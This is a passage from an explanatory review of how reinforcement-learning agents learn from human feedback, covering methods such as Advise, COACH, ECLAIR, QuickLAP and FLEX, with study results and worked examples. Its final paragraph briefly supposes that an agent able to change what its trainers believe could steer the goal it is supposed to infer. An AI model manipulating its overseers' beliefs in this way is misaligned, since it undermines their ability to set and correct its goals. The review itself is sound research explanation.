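This formula applies to each action separately. Griffith and colleagues then assume that the trainer has only one best action in mind, so a "wrong" for one action also counts in favour of the others. This gives a policy based purely on feedback. The agent also has a policy based on the rewards it has received, and Advise multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the robot can go only left or right, and its reward-based policy gives left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4. One "wrong" for left gives a feedback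 policy of 0.2 for left and 0.8 for right. The products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the robot now goes right with a probability of about 0.73. After a lot of experience, the robot's reward-based policy might give left 0.99 and right 0.01, and the same "wrong" would then leave left at 0.96.

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three other ways of using the same labels. Reward shaping adds a bonus or penalty to the reward. Action biasing adds it to the action values instead, and only when the agent is choosing an action. Control sharing sometimes uses the feedback alone to choose the action. The table shows the results for a small version of Pac-Man. Each score is the total reward over 300 episodes as a share of the maximum, scaled so that an agent without feedback scores zero.

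| Where the label acts | Labels always correct | Labels correct 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward (reward shaping) | 0.54 | −0.47 |
| Action values, when choosing (action biasing) | 0.58 | −0.33 |
| Next choice (control sharing) | 0.34 | −2.87 |
| Policy (Advise) | 0.77 | −0.01 |

When the labels were nearly random, they had little effect on Advise, while the other methods learned worse than they would have without feedback. But Advise had an advantage because the researchers gave it the correct value of *C*, whereas they had tuned the other methods for perfect labels and did not retune them. When they set Advise to assume that 55 percent of labels were correct and 80 percent actually were, it gained almost nothing from the feedback. In a Pac-Man test with feedback on half of the actions and 80 percent of the labels correct, action biasing beat Advise by 0.25 to 0.13.

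In a larger version of the road-crossing game Frogger, with 33,360 states, the three other methods had almost no effect at their old settings, while Advise still helped. Those settings control how quickly the influence of feedback fades, and a larger game takes longer to learn. Advise has no such setting. All of these labels came from a simulated trainer that knew the best action in every state. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, also questioned the paper's central distinction, arguing that counting "right" and "wrong" labels essentially converts them into values.

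### Feedback relative to what the agent usually does

TAMER and Advise both assume that a trainer's judgment of an action in a given state stays the same throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (harsh punishment) to 50 (generous praise).

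The dog was not really learning. In the first two episodes, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, others saw an "alright" dog that took a detour around them, and others saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared feedback on its first step, which was the same for everyone. Participants who had seen the bad dog gave an average of 9.8, praising the step as an improvement. Those who had already seen the detour gave −18.3 and those who had seen the best route gave −10.8, both criticizing the step as a failure to improve.

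This resembles a quantity that reinforcement learning already uses, the *advantage* of an action:

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

V(*s*) is the average value of the agent's actions in that state, weighted by how often it takes each one. In the earlier example, going right was worth −4 and going left −6. If the robot goes left three times out of four, V is −5.5, so the advantage is 1.5 for going right and −0.5 for going left. Once the robot nearly always goes right, V is close to −4, so the advantage is almost zero for going right and about −2 for going left. A trainer whose feedback followed the advantage would gradually stop praising the robot for a habit it had learned, and would criticize lapses more strongly.

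MacGlashan and colleagues built this reading into COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Many learning algorithms adjust the policy using an estimate of the advantage, but COACH uses the trainer's feedback *f* instead. Praise then makes an action more likely, and criticism makes it less likely. Suhr and Artzi used the same rule in CerealBar, but added a factor *c* for old feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapts COACH to deep neural networks and limits *f* to −1, 0 or 1, so a trainer can set the direction of the change but not its size.

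In COACH, any praise for an action strengthens it, but in TAMER, praise that is smaller than the model predicted can weaken the action. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, rewarding it with many quick presses that added up to a large number. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they praised it with a single press, it drove forward. Suppose TAMER's model predicted feedback of 5 for staying and 4 for driving. A single press is worth only 1, so the model lowers its prediction for staying to, say, 3, which is below its prediction for driving.

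One of the researchers used COACH to train the robot in five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined skills, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. Because the trainer was an expert using the team's own method, this is weak evidence about how ordinary users would do. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and COACH gave each button press less influence on earlier decisions than on recent ones. For an ordinary press, the influence halved about every half second. For a special press worth +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so the press could reward a whole sequence of actions. A trainer using speech could make the same distinction by saying "good turn" for a single action or "that whole run was good" for a sequence.

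The "C" in COACH stands for "convergent", meaning that the algorithm settles on a policy. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can settle on a policy suited to a discount factor of 1 when the task has a lower one, because it gives early and late steps equal weight. Their version, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step *t* by γ^*t*, where γ is the discount factor. They proved that E-COACH converges whether the trainer's numbers are one-step rewards, labels of right and wrong, or advantages.

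This is useful because a designer rarely knows which kind of feedback a trainer will give. But the proof assumes that the trainer is consistent, and it guarantees only a policy that small changes cannot improve, which may not be the best possible. Zhang and colleagues note that whether the other methods converge depends critically on whether the feedback matches their assumptions.

### One sentence, three changes

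ECLAIR uses several entry points at once. After each move, the system checks whether the trainer has spoken. If so, a speech recogniser transcribes the remark, and a language model receives the transcript and the robot's latest move. The model's instructions describe the task and the six actions, define evaluation, correction and guidance, and give a few examples. The model returns a value for each kind of feedback, or "None" if the trainer didn't give that kind. For "That's wrong! You should have gone right. Now try to go up!", it returns −1 for evaluation, "right" for correction and "up" for guidance.

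The evaluation *h*, which is 1 or −1, changes the value of the action that the robot took:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α(*h* − Q(*s*, *a*))

The learning rate α sets how far the old value moves towards the trainer's verdict. A correction changes the value of the action that the trainer named, *a*_c, and moves it towards 1:

Q(*s*, *a*_c) ← Q(*s*, *a*_c) + α(1 − Q(*s*, *a*_c))

In effect, the robot receives praise for something it didn't do. Guidance sets the next action without changing any values. Suppose α is 0.5 and the robot's values are 0.2 for going left and 0 for going right.

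| Part of the remark | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "That's wrong!" | 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.2) | Q(left) = −0.4 |
| "You should have gone right." | 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) | Q(right) = 0.5 |
| "Now try to go up!" | None | Next action: up |

If the other four actions also have values of 0, the robot will prefer to go right the next time it reaches this cell. The trainer has to add "good" after the move to record "up" directly in the values of the cell the robot has just moved into. The robot stores a separate value for each action in each of its 50 states, so learning to go right in one of them doesn't help it choose an action in the neighboring cell.

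For evaluations, this is essentially TAMER's update with a table in place of a general model. The values in the table therefore represent the trainer's opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1, and no longer total future reward. Mixing the two scales could lead the robot to choose an action because the trainer criticized it. In the example where the robot loses a point for each step, "That's wrong!" would raise the value of going left from −6 to −3.5, above the −4 for going right, so the robot would go left.

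A system that learns from both a person and a programmed reward has to reconcile the two. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (2024) combines a trainer's corrections with a programmed reward when neither is fully reliable. In tests on Atari games and simulated motorway driving, each helped make up for flaws in the other.

### What the ECLAIR trial measured

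Tarakli and colleagues recruited 12 people at Sheffield Hallam University to train the robot. It is unclear how many of them the results include, because one graph gives the number as 10, while the averages on a map of the robot's movements, such as 0.091 and 0.27, look like elevenths, which would suggest 11 people. Participants trained the robot once by speaking to ECLAIR and once with the two-button version of TAMER, in random order, for eight episodes each. The robot lost one point for each step it took, another 15 if it never picked up the cube, and another 10 if it put the cube in the wrong place.

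With ECLAIR, the robot came close to an expert's score in the first few episodes, while with TAMER it improved slowly and succeeded only towards the end. Tarakli and colleagues reported that ECLAIR's success rate was more than 70 percent higher, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. People gave ECLAIR more feedback at first, but from the third episode they gave it less than they gave TAMER, and the amount fell towards zero. Evaluation was the most common kind of feedback, closely followed by guidance. Corrections were much rarer, probably because a robot that has just followed good guidance has made no mistake to correct.

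The trial comparing ECLAIR with TAMER supports the claim that evaluation, correction and guidance together work better than evaluation alone. It does not establish that words train a robot faster than buttons, because ECLAIR's trainers, unlike TAMER's, could also tell the robot which action to take. A fairer control would have given people buttons for corrections and directions as well, so that both groups could convey the same information and only one used speech.

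Another problem with the scores is that guidance steered the robot during the scored episodes. If a trainer had named every move, the robot could have scored well in the first episode without learning anything. The fall in feedback is somewhat reassuring. The robot still did well in the later episodes, when people were saying little, so it must have been relying on values it had learned. A final episode with a silent trainer would have tested this directly.

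The researchers also checked the language model on 20 sample remarks. Its accuracy changed little when they removed the examples from its instructions, reworded the instructions, or translated the remarks into Arabic, French, Italian and Spanish. The test was small, with remarks about only six simple actions, and the researchers warn that more complex tasks might give different results.

### How long advice should last

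Guidance in ECLAIR lasts for one move, so a trainer who wants the robot to cross the table has to keep saying "right". Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, instead treat a spoken direction as a push. The agent moves that way until "friction" stops it after a set number of steps. It also stores the advice for every state it passes through, and follows it again whenever it returns to one of those states, even if it has learned to prefer another action. Only newer advice can replace the old. In states where it has no advice, the agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning.

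To choose how many steps a remark should affect, designers multiply the number of seconds they want between remarks by the number of steps the agent takes per second. Krening and Feigh suggest starting with two to eight seconds. They tested the method in a game where the agent had to find an injured person in a building with a radiation leak and bring them to the exit. When advice lasted five steps, a simulated trainer needed only two words, "down" and "right", to get the agent through in ten steps, from the first episode onwards. With four words, the trainer could guide it along a safer route of 12 steps.

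The safer route earned 100 points, and the shorter one, which passed the radiation, earned 102. An agent that only maximized reward would eventually ignore the advice and take the shorter route. This agent kept to the trainer's route, which Krening and Feigh regard as a strength. They argue that people who train an agent often want it to do the task their way, and feel powerless if it later goes back to its own way.

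Following advice for several steps can also spread mistakes. In another simulation, advice arrived at random on 20 percent of steps. Agents that followed each piece of advice for five steps did better at first than agents that followed it for one, but worse later. They kept following advice in places where it sent them into a wall, and they kept walking into that wall until the simulated trainer happened to correct them. Krening and Feigh argue that a person would notice and step in, and that the fault lies with the simulation.

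Twenty-four people then trained two agents by voice. One agent used Newtonian Action Advice and took the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". The other used policy shaping, and people could praise or criticise it in any words they liked. Software built to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones sorted these comments into positive and negative. None of the participants was an expert in machine learning. They included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a former Marine, according to an earlier version of the paper (Krening, 2018).

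People gave the two agents about the same number of remarks, but the one that took directions needed less training time, finished the task in fewer steps and earned more reward. Participants also found it less frustrating, quicker to respond, clearer in how it used what they said, and more intelligent. Because people spoke to both agents, this study avoids the main problem with the ECLAIR trial, and it suggests that telling an agent what to do helps more than telling it how it did. The study doesn't completely isolate the effect of the kind of information, because the comments went through the film-review software, which may have misread some of them, whereas four fixed words are hard to misread.

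Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, let the advice fade instead. Their system, A3PS, plays Frogger and contains two networks that score the possible actions. One learns from the game's rewards. The other relies on advice in English and stays fixed during training. The system mixes their scores,

α · A_advice + (1 − α) · A_experience,

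converts the result into probabilities and takes the most probable action. Here α is the weight of the advice. The researchers cut it by 0.2 every 2,000 episodes until it reached zero at around episode 6,000. For the remaining 4,500 episodes, the agent relied only on what it had learned from rewards.

A3PS got its advice from a network while it learned, with no person watching. The researchers had trained the network on 1,935 explanations of good moves that people had written beforehand, so that it could produce similar advice for whatever was on the screen. The results are therefore about mixing advice with experience, and not about live feedback. With frequent rewards, A3PS quickly found a decent policy, while an agent without advice struggled to reach the goal for about 3,000 episodes. The researchers then removed every reward except 400 points for reaching the goal and a penalty of 20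 for dying. The agent without advice learned to stay put, which avoided the penalty. A3PS learned to reach the goal and still reached it after the advice stopped.

When the trainer's advice conflicts with the reward, an agent using Newtonian Action Advice follows the advice, one using A3PS eventually follows the reward, and one using policy shaping follows whichever has stronger evidence behind it. Letting the advice fade makes sense if the reward is correct and the advice is a beginner's rough guess. But if the person cares about something the reward leaves out, such as staying away from radiation, the agent will stop taking it into account as the advice fades.

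### Changing what the agent may do

The strictest option is to stop the agent from taking certain actions. Zhang and colleagues describe systems in which a person watches an agent train and blocks catastrophic actions, and a classifier learns from these interventions to block similar ones. In *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, van Waveren, Pek and colleagues (2022) used rules that non-experts wrote after a robot had failed. Each rule becomes a *shield*, a filter between the action the agent chooses and the one it takes. A shield can forbid an action, replace a missing item with another, or replace an action with a better sequence of actions. The robot then trains again with the shield in place.

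In one study, 28 people considered three failures by a simulated kitchen robot. It couldn't make a salad because there were no tomato slices left, it couldn't bake a cake because the wheat flour had run out, and it got stuck on a carpet while delivering coffee. On average, 77 percent of participants understood what had gone wrong. Between 61 and 71 percent, depending on the task, wrote a rule in English that would fix the problem, such as fetching a whole tomato and slicing it. Even people whose English answers were correct struggled to express them with visual programming blocks.

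Correct rules made retraining easier. The salad robot learned its task about 30 percent faster with a shield. The cake robot learned its task in 104 episodes on average with a shield, but couldn't learn it reliably even in 500 without one. In the coffee task, a shield that blocked moves onto the carpet let the robot learn in 24 episodes on average. When the researchers instead gave the robot a penalty of −1 for stepping on the carpet, it needed 25 percent more episodes and progressed less steadily. A shield prevents the mistake, whereas the robot learns from a penalty only after making the mistake, often several times.

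A shield also enforces a bad rule as strictly as a good one. One participant's rule for fixing the salad was to fetch a plate and then a tomato slice. There were still no slices, so the attempt failed and triggered the rule again, in an endless loop. The researchers suggest counting how often a shield steps in, since a long run of corrections is a sign that the rule is wrong.

The researchers also grouped the answers by their wording, and 83 percent ended up in the correct group, because good answers tended to resemble one another. But a bad rule can be hard to spot from the robot's performance. For the coffee task, another participant told the robot to move down, right and then up. The robot with this rule learned fastest and earned the most reward of all the versions tested, because those moves happened to lead to the delivery point in that kitchen. In a different kitchen, the same moves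 might take the robot further away. The researchers propose trying each rule in several layouts before relying on it.

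## How can an agent work out a person's goal from their comments?

If a person tells a coffee robot to keep off the carpet, the robot can plan its own route in any kitchen where it can recognise a carpet, whereas telling it to move down, right and then up solves the problem for only one kitchen. People rarely state their goals this clearly, but most of their comments contain some evidence about them. "That's wrong" suggests that something about the last move was bad, and "you should have gone right" suggests that moving right would have been better. An agent can collect this evidence, use it to estimate the reward the trainer has in mind, and plan to maximise that reward.

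Researchers call the task of estimating a reward from a person's behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and looks for the behaviour. They usually describe the reward in terms of *features*, properties of a situation that the agent can measure, such as whether it is on the carpet or how far it is from a cup. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum:

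R(*s*, *a*) = *w*₁φ₁(*s*, *a*) + *w*₂φ₂(*s*, *a*) + …

Here φ₁ is the value of the first feature when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and the weight *w*₁ is how much the trainer likes or dislikes that feature. The agent can measure the features but has to estimate the weights.

With features, a comment can affect states that nobody has commented on, whereas ECLAIR's robot has to learn about each cell separately. Suppose the trainer's criticism lowered the weight of the feature "next to the edge of the table." Every cell along the edge would become less attractive, including cells the robot had never visited, and so would cells along the edges of other tables.

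This approach requires the agent to know roughly what its actions will do, because otherwise it can't plan for the reward it has estimated. The features also have to include whatever the trainer cares about. If no feature distinguishes carpet from tiles, for example, no set of weights can represent the trainer's wish to keep the agent off the carpet.

### Turning a comment into an equation

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) tested the idea with an online game. A player has eight seconds to steer a robot around a field and collect coloured shapes from its four corners, which is only enough time to reach one corner. Each shape is worth between −10 and 10 points. Only a trainer can see the values, and the trainer types comments after each round. Pink squares may be worth the most in one game and blue circles in another, so the player has to learn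 from the comments what to collect.

When an agent takes the player's place, its program splits each comment at the punctuation marks. For each piece, it calculates a *sentiment*, a number for how positive or negative the words are, using a tool designed for social media posts. It then works out which features the sentiment is about, and this depends on the kind of remark. These examples come from the study:

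| Remark | Kind | Sentiment | Features it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | Evaluative | +17 | Those of the objects the robot collected |
| "Top left would have been better" | Corrective | +17 | Those of the objects in the top left corner |
| "I think Yellow is bad" | Descriptive | −16 | Yellow |

*Descriptive feedback* is about what matters to the trainer, and doesn't have to mention any action. It is the most direct of the three kinds of evidence, because the program doesn't have to work out which features the trainer had in mind.

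Each remark then gives an equation:

sentiment ≈ *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + …

where *f*₁ is the first feature's share of whatever the remark is about. The program estimates the weights by Bayesian linear regression. It starts with every weight at 0 and a wide margin of uncertainty (a standard deviation of 5), and each new remark moves the weights towards values that would explain it.

Suppose that a game has only pink squares, yellow circles and blue triangles. The robot collects three pink squares and one yellow circle, and the trainer says "Good job", which the program scores as +5. The trainer then adds "Yellow is bad", which it scores as −10. The two equations are

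¾*w*(pink) + ¼*w*(yellow) ≈ 5

*w*(yellow) ≈ −10

With the study's settings for uncertainty, the estimates change as follows.

| | Pink squares | Yellow circles | Blue triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After "Good job" | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0 |
| After "Yellow is bad" | 9.6 | −9.7 | 0 |

The praise at first raises the estimated value of both kinds of object, and raises it more for pink squares because the robot collected more of them. The second remark lowers the estimate for yellow circles but also raises the estimate for pink squares, which the trainer didn't mention. If the yellow circle was bad, the pink squares must have been good enough to earn the praise anyway. In the next round, the robot can go to whichever corner has the most pink squares and leave the yellow circles, even though the layout is new.

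Blue triangles keep their starting weight of 0, but this estimate is still very uncertain. Before each round, the program draws a random set of plausible weights and plans with them. The robot therefore sometimes tries blue triangles, which gives the trainer a reason to comment on them.

### What people leave out

To find out how people give such feedback, Sumers and colleagues first had 104 pairs of people play ten rounds each, with one person training and the other playing. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63 percent of rounds, descriptive feedback in 34 percent and corrections in 6 percent. Trainers tended to start by describing which objects were good, then moved on to simple praise as the players improved. Corrections may have been rare because it is harder to describe the best set of objects than to name a good colour. The researchers kept all games in the data, including those where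 players ignored their trainers or trainers sent irrelevant messages.

The trainers also left a lot unsaid. Someone who typed "pink circles" usually meant that pink circles were good, but the words have no sentiment. The method described so far, which the researchers call the *literal* learner, would treat the remark as evidence that pink circles are worth nothing. Their *pragmatic* learner therefore adds two assumptions. It counts a neutral remark as praise, with a sentiment of +15. It also assumes that people mention what matters, so after each remark it lowers the weights of all features the remark did not concern.

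A third version, the *neural* learner, is a small neural network with no rules about sentiment or features. It predicts the weights directly from the words and the features of the collected objects. The researchers trained it on 388 rounds from the games between people and created more examples by swapping the colours and shapes in both the objects and the comments.

They then recruited 148 new trainers and paired each with one of the three learners. These trainers commented live, and the agent updated its weights before the next round. The researchers also ran the learners on comments that trainers in the earlier games had addressed to someone else. The scores below are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

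| Player | Replayed comments | Live trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Pragmatic learner | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Neural learner | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Person | – | 44.3 |

With live trainers, the pragmatic learner did almost as well as a person, although the people had the advantage of seeing their scores after each round. Live comments were not significantly better than replayed ones overall, but their advantage grew from round to round, as one would expect if trainers adapt their comments to what the agent has just done. The neural learner did badly with negative descriptive remarks, such as "yellow is bad", because its training data contained few of them.

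The pragmatic learner's success shows that silence can be informative, but its rule suits this game better than it would suit a home. The game has nine kinds of object, all in view, so a trainer who names one has probably picked an important one. Even in the game, the rule can go wrong. In the example above, "Yellow is bad" would also lower the weight of pink squares. In a home, a person might not mention the cat until the robot goes near it.

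In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) draw a more cautious conclusion from what people leave out. In their method, a person watches one movement of a robot arm and says how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove". This implies that the person would prefer the changed movement to the original, and probably to the result of any other change they could have asked for, such as moving faster. They may still want the arm to move faster, but distance was the more pressing problem.

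Before anyone gives feedback, the researchers train two neural networks on pairs of movements and sentences about how the movements differ. One network turns a movement into a list of numbers, φ, and the other turns a sentence into a list of the same length, ψ. Training arranges the lists so that adding the sentence to the movement gives approximately the list for the improved movement:

φ(new) = φ(old) + ψ

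A reward model *r* then scores both movements, and the estimated probability that the person prefers the new one is

P = *e*^*r*(new) / (*e*^*r*(new) + *e*^*r*(old))

The probability is 0.5 if the two movements have the same score, and about 0.73 if the new one scores one point more. The system adjusts the reward model to raise this probability. It then does the same with comparisons between the requested change and changes the person didn't request. In simulations, using both kinds of comparison worked better than using either alone.

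Ten people tried the method on a real robot arm that had to take a spoon off a wall without passing over a pan. Each person typed 20 comments and made 20 choices between pairs of movements, the usual way of collecting preferences. On average, they rated the comment-based method 23.9 percent higher. Each comment took 11.3 percent less time than a choice, including typing time, though people had only one movement to watch instead of two. Nine people found comments time-efficient, compared with one for choices, but eight found choices convenient, compared with six for comments.

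The reward model learned during the session, but the robot didn't learn a new policy and could only pick the best of a set of movements the researchers had prepared. The system also showed people movements at random, so they saw what it had learned only after every fifth comment. A follow-up, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), had the system choose the movement likely to teach it the most. People rated this version 8.31 percent higher than random selection. MAPLE (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) also chooses its own questions, and it uses a language model to help estimate preferences from comments and rankings together.

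### Comments about part of an attempt

A trainer may like one part of an attempt and dislike another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Text Feedback* (Martin-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2024) gives the example "the start is good, but the end is bad". Sumers and colleagues' program would split this at the comma but apply both parts to the whole attempt, so the praise and criticism would largely cancel out.

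The same researchers developed an alternative in *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026). A language model receives the comment, the agent's path, and the names and positions of nearby landmarks. It first decides whether the comment is an evaluation or a correction, then lists the states the comment refers to and labels each one 1 for good or 0 for bad. These labels train a reward model, which the agent uses to plan a new path. For example, "Go above the clock" gives the cell above the clock a label of 1, even if the agent has never been there.

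In the main experiment, the agent crossed a grid of 50 cells in ten steps, moving only up or right. People could see the target path the agent had to follow and a few household objects that served as landmarks. The reward model estimated the probability that each cell was on the path. This probability was 0.5 for an unmentioned cell, 0.75 after one good label, and 0.25 after one bad label. The 26 participants, mostly university students, gave 772 pieces of feedback live. They gave four comments or choices for each target path, and the agent replanned after each one.

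At first the comments worked no better than choices between two paths, because people often referred to things that the language model had no information about. One person wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but the path and the star were what the agent was trying to find. Others compared the attempt with an earlier one, which was not in the model's input. The researchers then gave some participants a short list of instructions, asking them not to mention the path or the star, compare attempts or give directions such as "go up", but to say which positions were good or bad, using step numbers or landmarks.

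With these instructions, a single comment reduced the number of wrong steps by 42 percent. This was a larger reduction than an agent achieved with a correct label for every cell it had visited, because people could also point to cells it hadn't visited. After four comments, the agent followed the path perfectly in 25.5 percent of cases, compared with 25.0 percent for the agent with correct labels. Agents trained with uninstructed comments, overall sentiment or choices between paths never followed it perfectly.

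So people got good results from comments only once they had learned how to phrase them. Even then, only about 71 percent of the language model's labels were correct. A stronger language model would probably make fewer mistakes. When the researchers reran the same comments offline through several models, the better ones generally left fewer wrong steps. But people had written those comments about the original agent's paths, so we can't tell from the replay how they would have responded to a better agent. Even the best model in the replay produced a perfect path in only 8.8 percent of cases without the instructions, and no model can find a grey path that is missing from its input.

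The grid experiment also shows that estimating a reward doesn't by itself make comments generalise. The reward model was a table that treated each cell separately, so labelling one cell as good didn't change the estimates for the cells around it. The planner could use that label wherever the agent was on the grid, but it would have to start again in a new room. For larger tasks, the researchers replaced the table with a neural network, which can give similar scores to similar states. A simulated two-jointed arm then earned 40 percent more reward after ten comments, though one of the researchers wrote them.

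In another test, the agent had to turn a Rubik's cube until the front showed an orange X. It succeeded after ten comments, whereas an agent with a programmed reward for each correct square got stuck with three of the five in place. The programmed reward was accurate, but it didn't help the agent get past a position where most moves would make the pattern worse. A person watching could notice that the agent was stuck and comment on a square that was still wrong.

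### What "too close" leaves open

Suppose a car passes between a traffic cone and a puddle, and the passenger says "too close!" The car has to work out which object the passenger means, how much more room to leave, and whether the extra room is worth slowing down or changing lanes for. Sentiment is little help here. If the sentiment program found no emotion in the words, the pragmatic learner would count them as praise.

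Yang and colleagues' method can use a comment such as "move farther from the stove" to find the direction of the change, but not its size. Their training gives the vectors that represent sentences roughly the same length, so the vectors for "a little farther" and "much farther" differ less than they should. A person can compensate by repeating the comment until the distance is right, but this takes time.

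A physical correction can supply what the words leave out. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a push on the controls with a spoken explanation. On its own, a push is ambiguous too. A driver who steers away from a cone may also move closer to a puddle and out of the lane. A system that learns only from the push would treat all of these changes as intended.

QuickLAP uses one language model to pick out the features that the remark is about, and another to suggest how much each weight should change and how confident it is. The program then changes the weight of feature *i* by

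(σ²·ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λσ² + 1)

ΔΦᵢ is the change the push causes in the feature, and μᵢ is the change in weight the language model suggests. σ² is small when the language model is confident, which reduces the influence of the push. Λ is small for features that the remark is about and large for the others, so the weights of the others hardly change.

Suppose the push moves the car one unit farther from the cone and one unit closer to the puddle. Let Λ be 1 for relevant features and 100 for the rest. For "Stay away from the cones!", the language model gives +2 for distance from cones, with high confidence (σ² = 0.1), and nothing for puddles (σ² = 9). For "Stay away!", it marks both features as relevant and gives +0.5 for each, with moderate confidence (σ² = 1).

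| Feedback | Change in weight for distance from cones | Change in weight for distance from puddles |
|---|---|---|
| Push alone | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Push and "Stay away!" | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Push and "Stay away from the cones!" | +1.91 | −0.01 |

From the push alone, the car learns to favor puddles as strongly as it avoids cones. The vague remark reduces this mistake, and the specific one almost eliminates it.

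Abi Nader and colleagues first tested the system with simulated trainers. In a scene with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.076, compared with 0.594 for pushes alone. But a version that updated the weights using only language did about as well as the full system, although its language model still received information about the push. The simulated trainers also used phrases that matched the car's features, such as "steer clear of the cone".

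The results were different when 15 non-experts trained a simulated car live, correcting it with a steering wheel and their voices, and then watched it drive with the weights it had learned. The full system had a significantly lower error than both the language-only and push-only versions, and people preferred it to both. They also found it more understandable and collaborative than the push-only version, but not significantly easier to use. Real trainers were less precise than simulated ones. One told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", which the language model could correct because there was a cone on the road and no coin.

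An earlier trial with 12 experts and a robot arm did not show this advantage over language alone, perhaps because experts name features more accurately. Each correction in these studies took roughly three to six seconds to process, including a second of recording. The researchers expect faster models to bring this below a second, but with the delays they measured, a moving car could pass several more cones before its weights changed.

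### When the agent lacks the feature

All of these methods limit what a comment can be about. Sumers and colleagues wrote a list of words for each colour and shape, so that "magenta" and "violet" both counted as pink. A comment about something outside the list gives the program no weight to adjust. Yang and colleagues' method doesn't need such a list, but it only handles comments about objects that appeared in its training data. In the QuickLAP study, people often said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't match any of the car's features. The language model then gave its suggestion a lower confidence, so the push counted for more. The car could still learn something, but it could not represent a preference for the right lane.

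A system called FLEX, described in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), changes the features themselves. Suppose a robot is carrying coffee across a table and someone says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the existing features cover this concern. If they don't, it adds one for distance from the laptop and writes code to measure it. It then looks for the intention behind the remark and may widen the feature to cover all electronic devices. Finally, it removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

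The comments determine which features the robot considers. FLEX then uses demonstrations, which are examples of the movement done well, to estimate how much each feature matters. A demonstration alone would leave the features unclear, because an arm that curves around a laptop may also be curving around the bowl beside it.

The researchers compared FLEX with three other systems in a simulated grid. They started each system with a faulty set of features and gave it one comment and some simulated demonstrations. They scored the robot's behavior from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible).

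| System | Feature missing | Feature too narrow | Irrelevant feature | All three faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Only removes features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One open-ended request to a language model | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

FLEX and the open-ended request both used GPT-4o, so FLEX did better because it divides the job into steps. A stronger model might have less need for these steps. Systems that could make only one kind of edit did worst when a feature was too narrow. In that case, a person would also have to repeat the most corrections, one for each device on the table.

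Twelve people then tried FLEX and the two single-edit systems. With each system, they watched a simulated arm in five successive situations and typed corrections, and the arm updated its reward after each one. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both other systems for understanding what they meant, but not for ease of use. In a separate offline test, the researchers combined these corrections with demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward. Nobody has yet shown that FLEX works when a person corrects a physical robot and watches it change.

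The study also assigned participants a goal. It showed them a goal trajectory beside the robot's own and asked them to make the two match. The trials of QuickLAP, *From Words To Rewards* and the shape-collecting game did much the same, because researchers need a known goal to measure the error. People with their own goals may be vaguer about them, or change their minds when they see what the robot does.

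FLEX's generalisations depend on what most people would want. Nathan Dennler, one of the researchers, explains in *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands* (Chu, 2026) that language models learn the connection between liquids and broken devices from what people have written online. This works for laptops and phones, but the researchers acknowledge that it fails for personal or unusual preferences. If someone wants the robot to avoid one particular laptop but doesn't mind about the old phone beside it, the robot will still avoid both.

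FLEX also ignores information in a comment about how much a feature matters. If someone says "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX finds that it already has the right feature and learns nothing from "even further". QuickLAP could increase the feature's weight, but only if it already had the feature. The FLEX researchers suggest extending their system to both add missing features and adjust the weights of existing ones.

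Even with a complete set of features, an agent could infer the wrong goal, because a comment also depends on what the trainer expects to happen. Suppose a person thinks the arm stops slowly, but it can stop at once. They will say "too close" long before the coffee is in danger, and the robot will infer that they care more about the laptop than they do. Most methods assume that the trainer and the agent understand the effects of actions in the same way. West, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption in a randomised trial that manipulated what 211 people believed about movement in a grid world. Correcting a trainer's mistaken belief could improve the feedback, but an agent that can change what trainers believe can also influence the goal it is supposed to infer.

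## How does a correction become a lasting skill?

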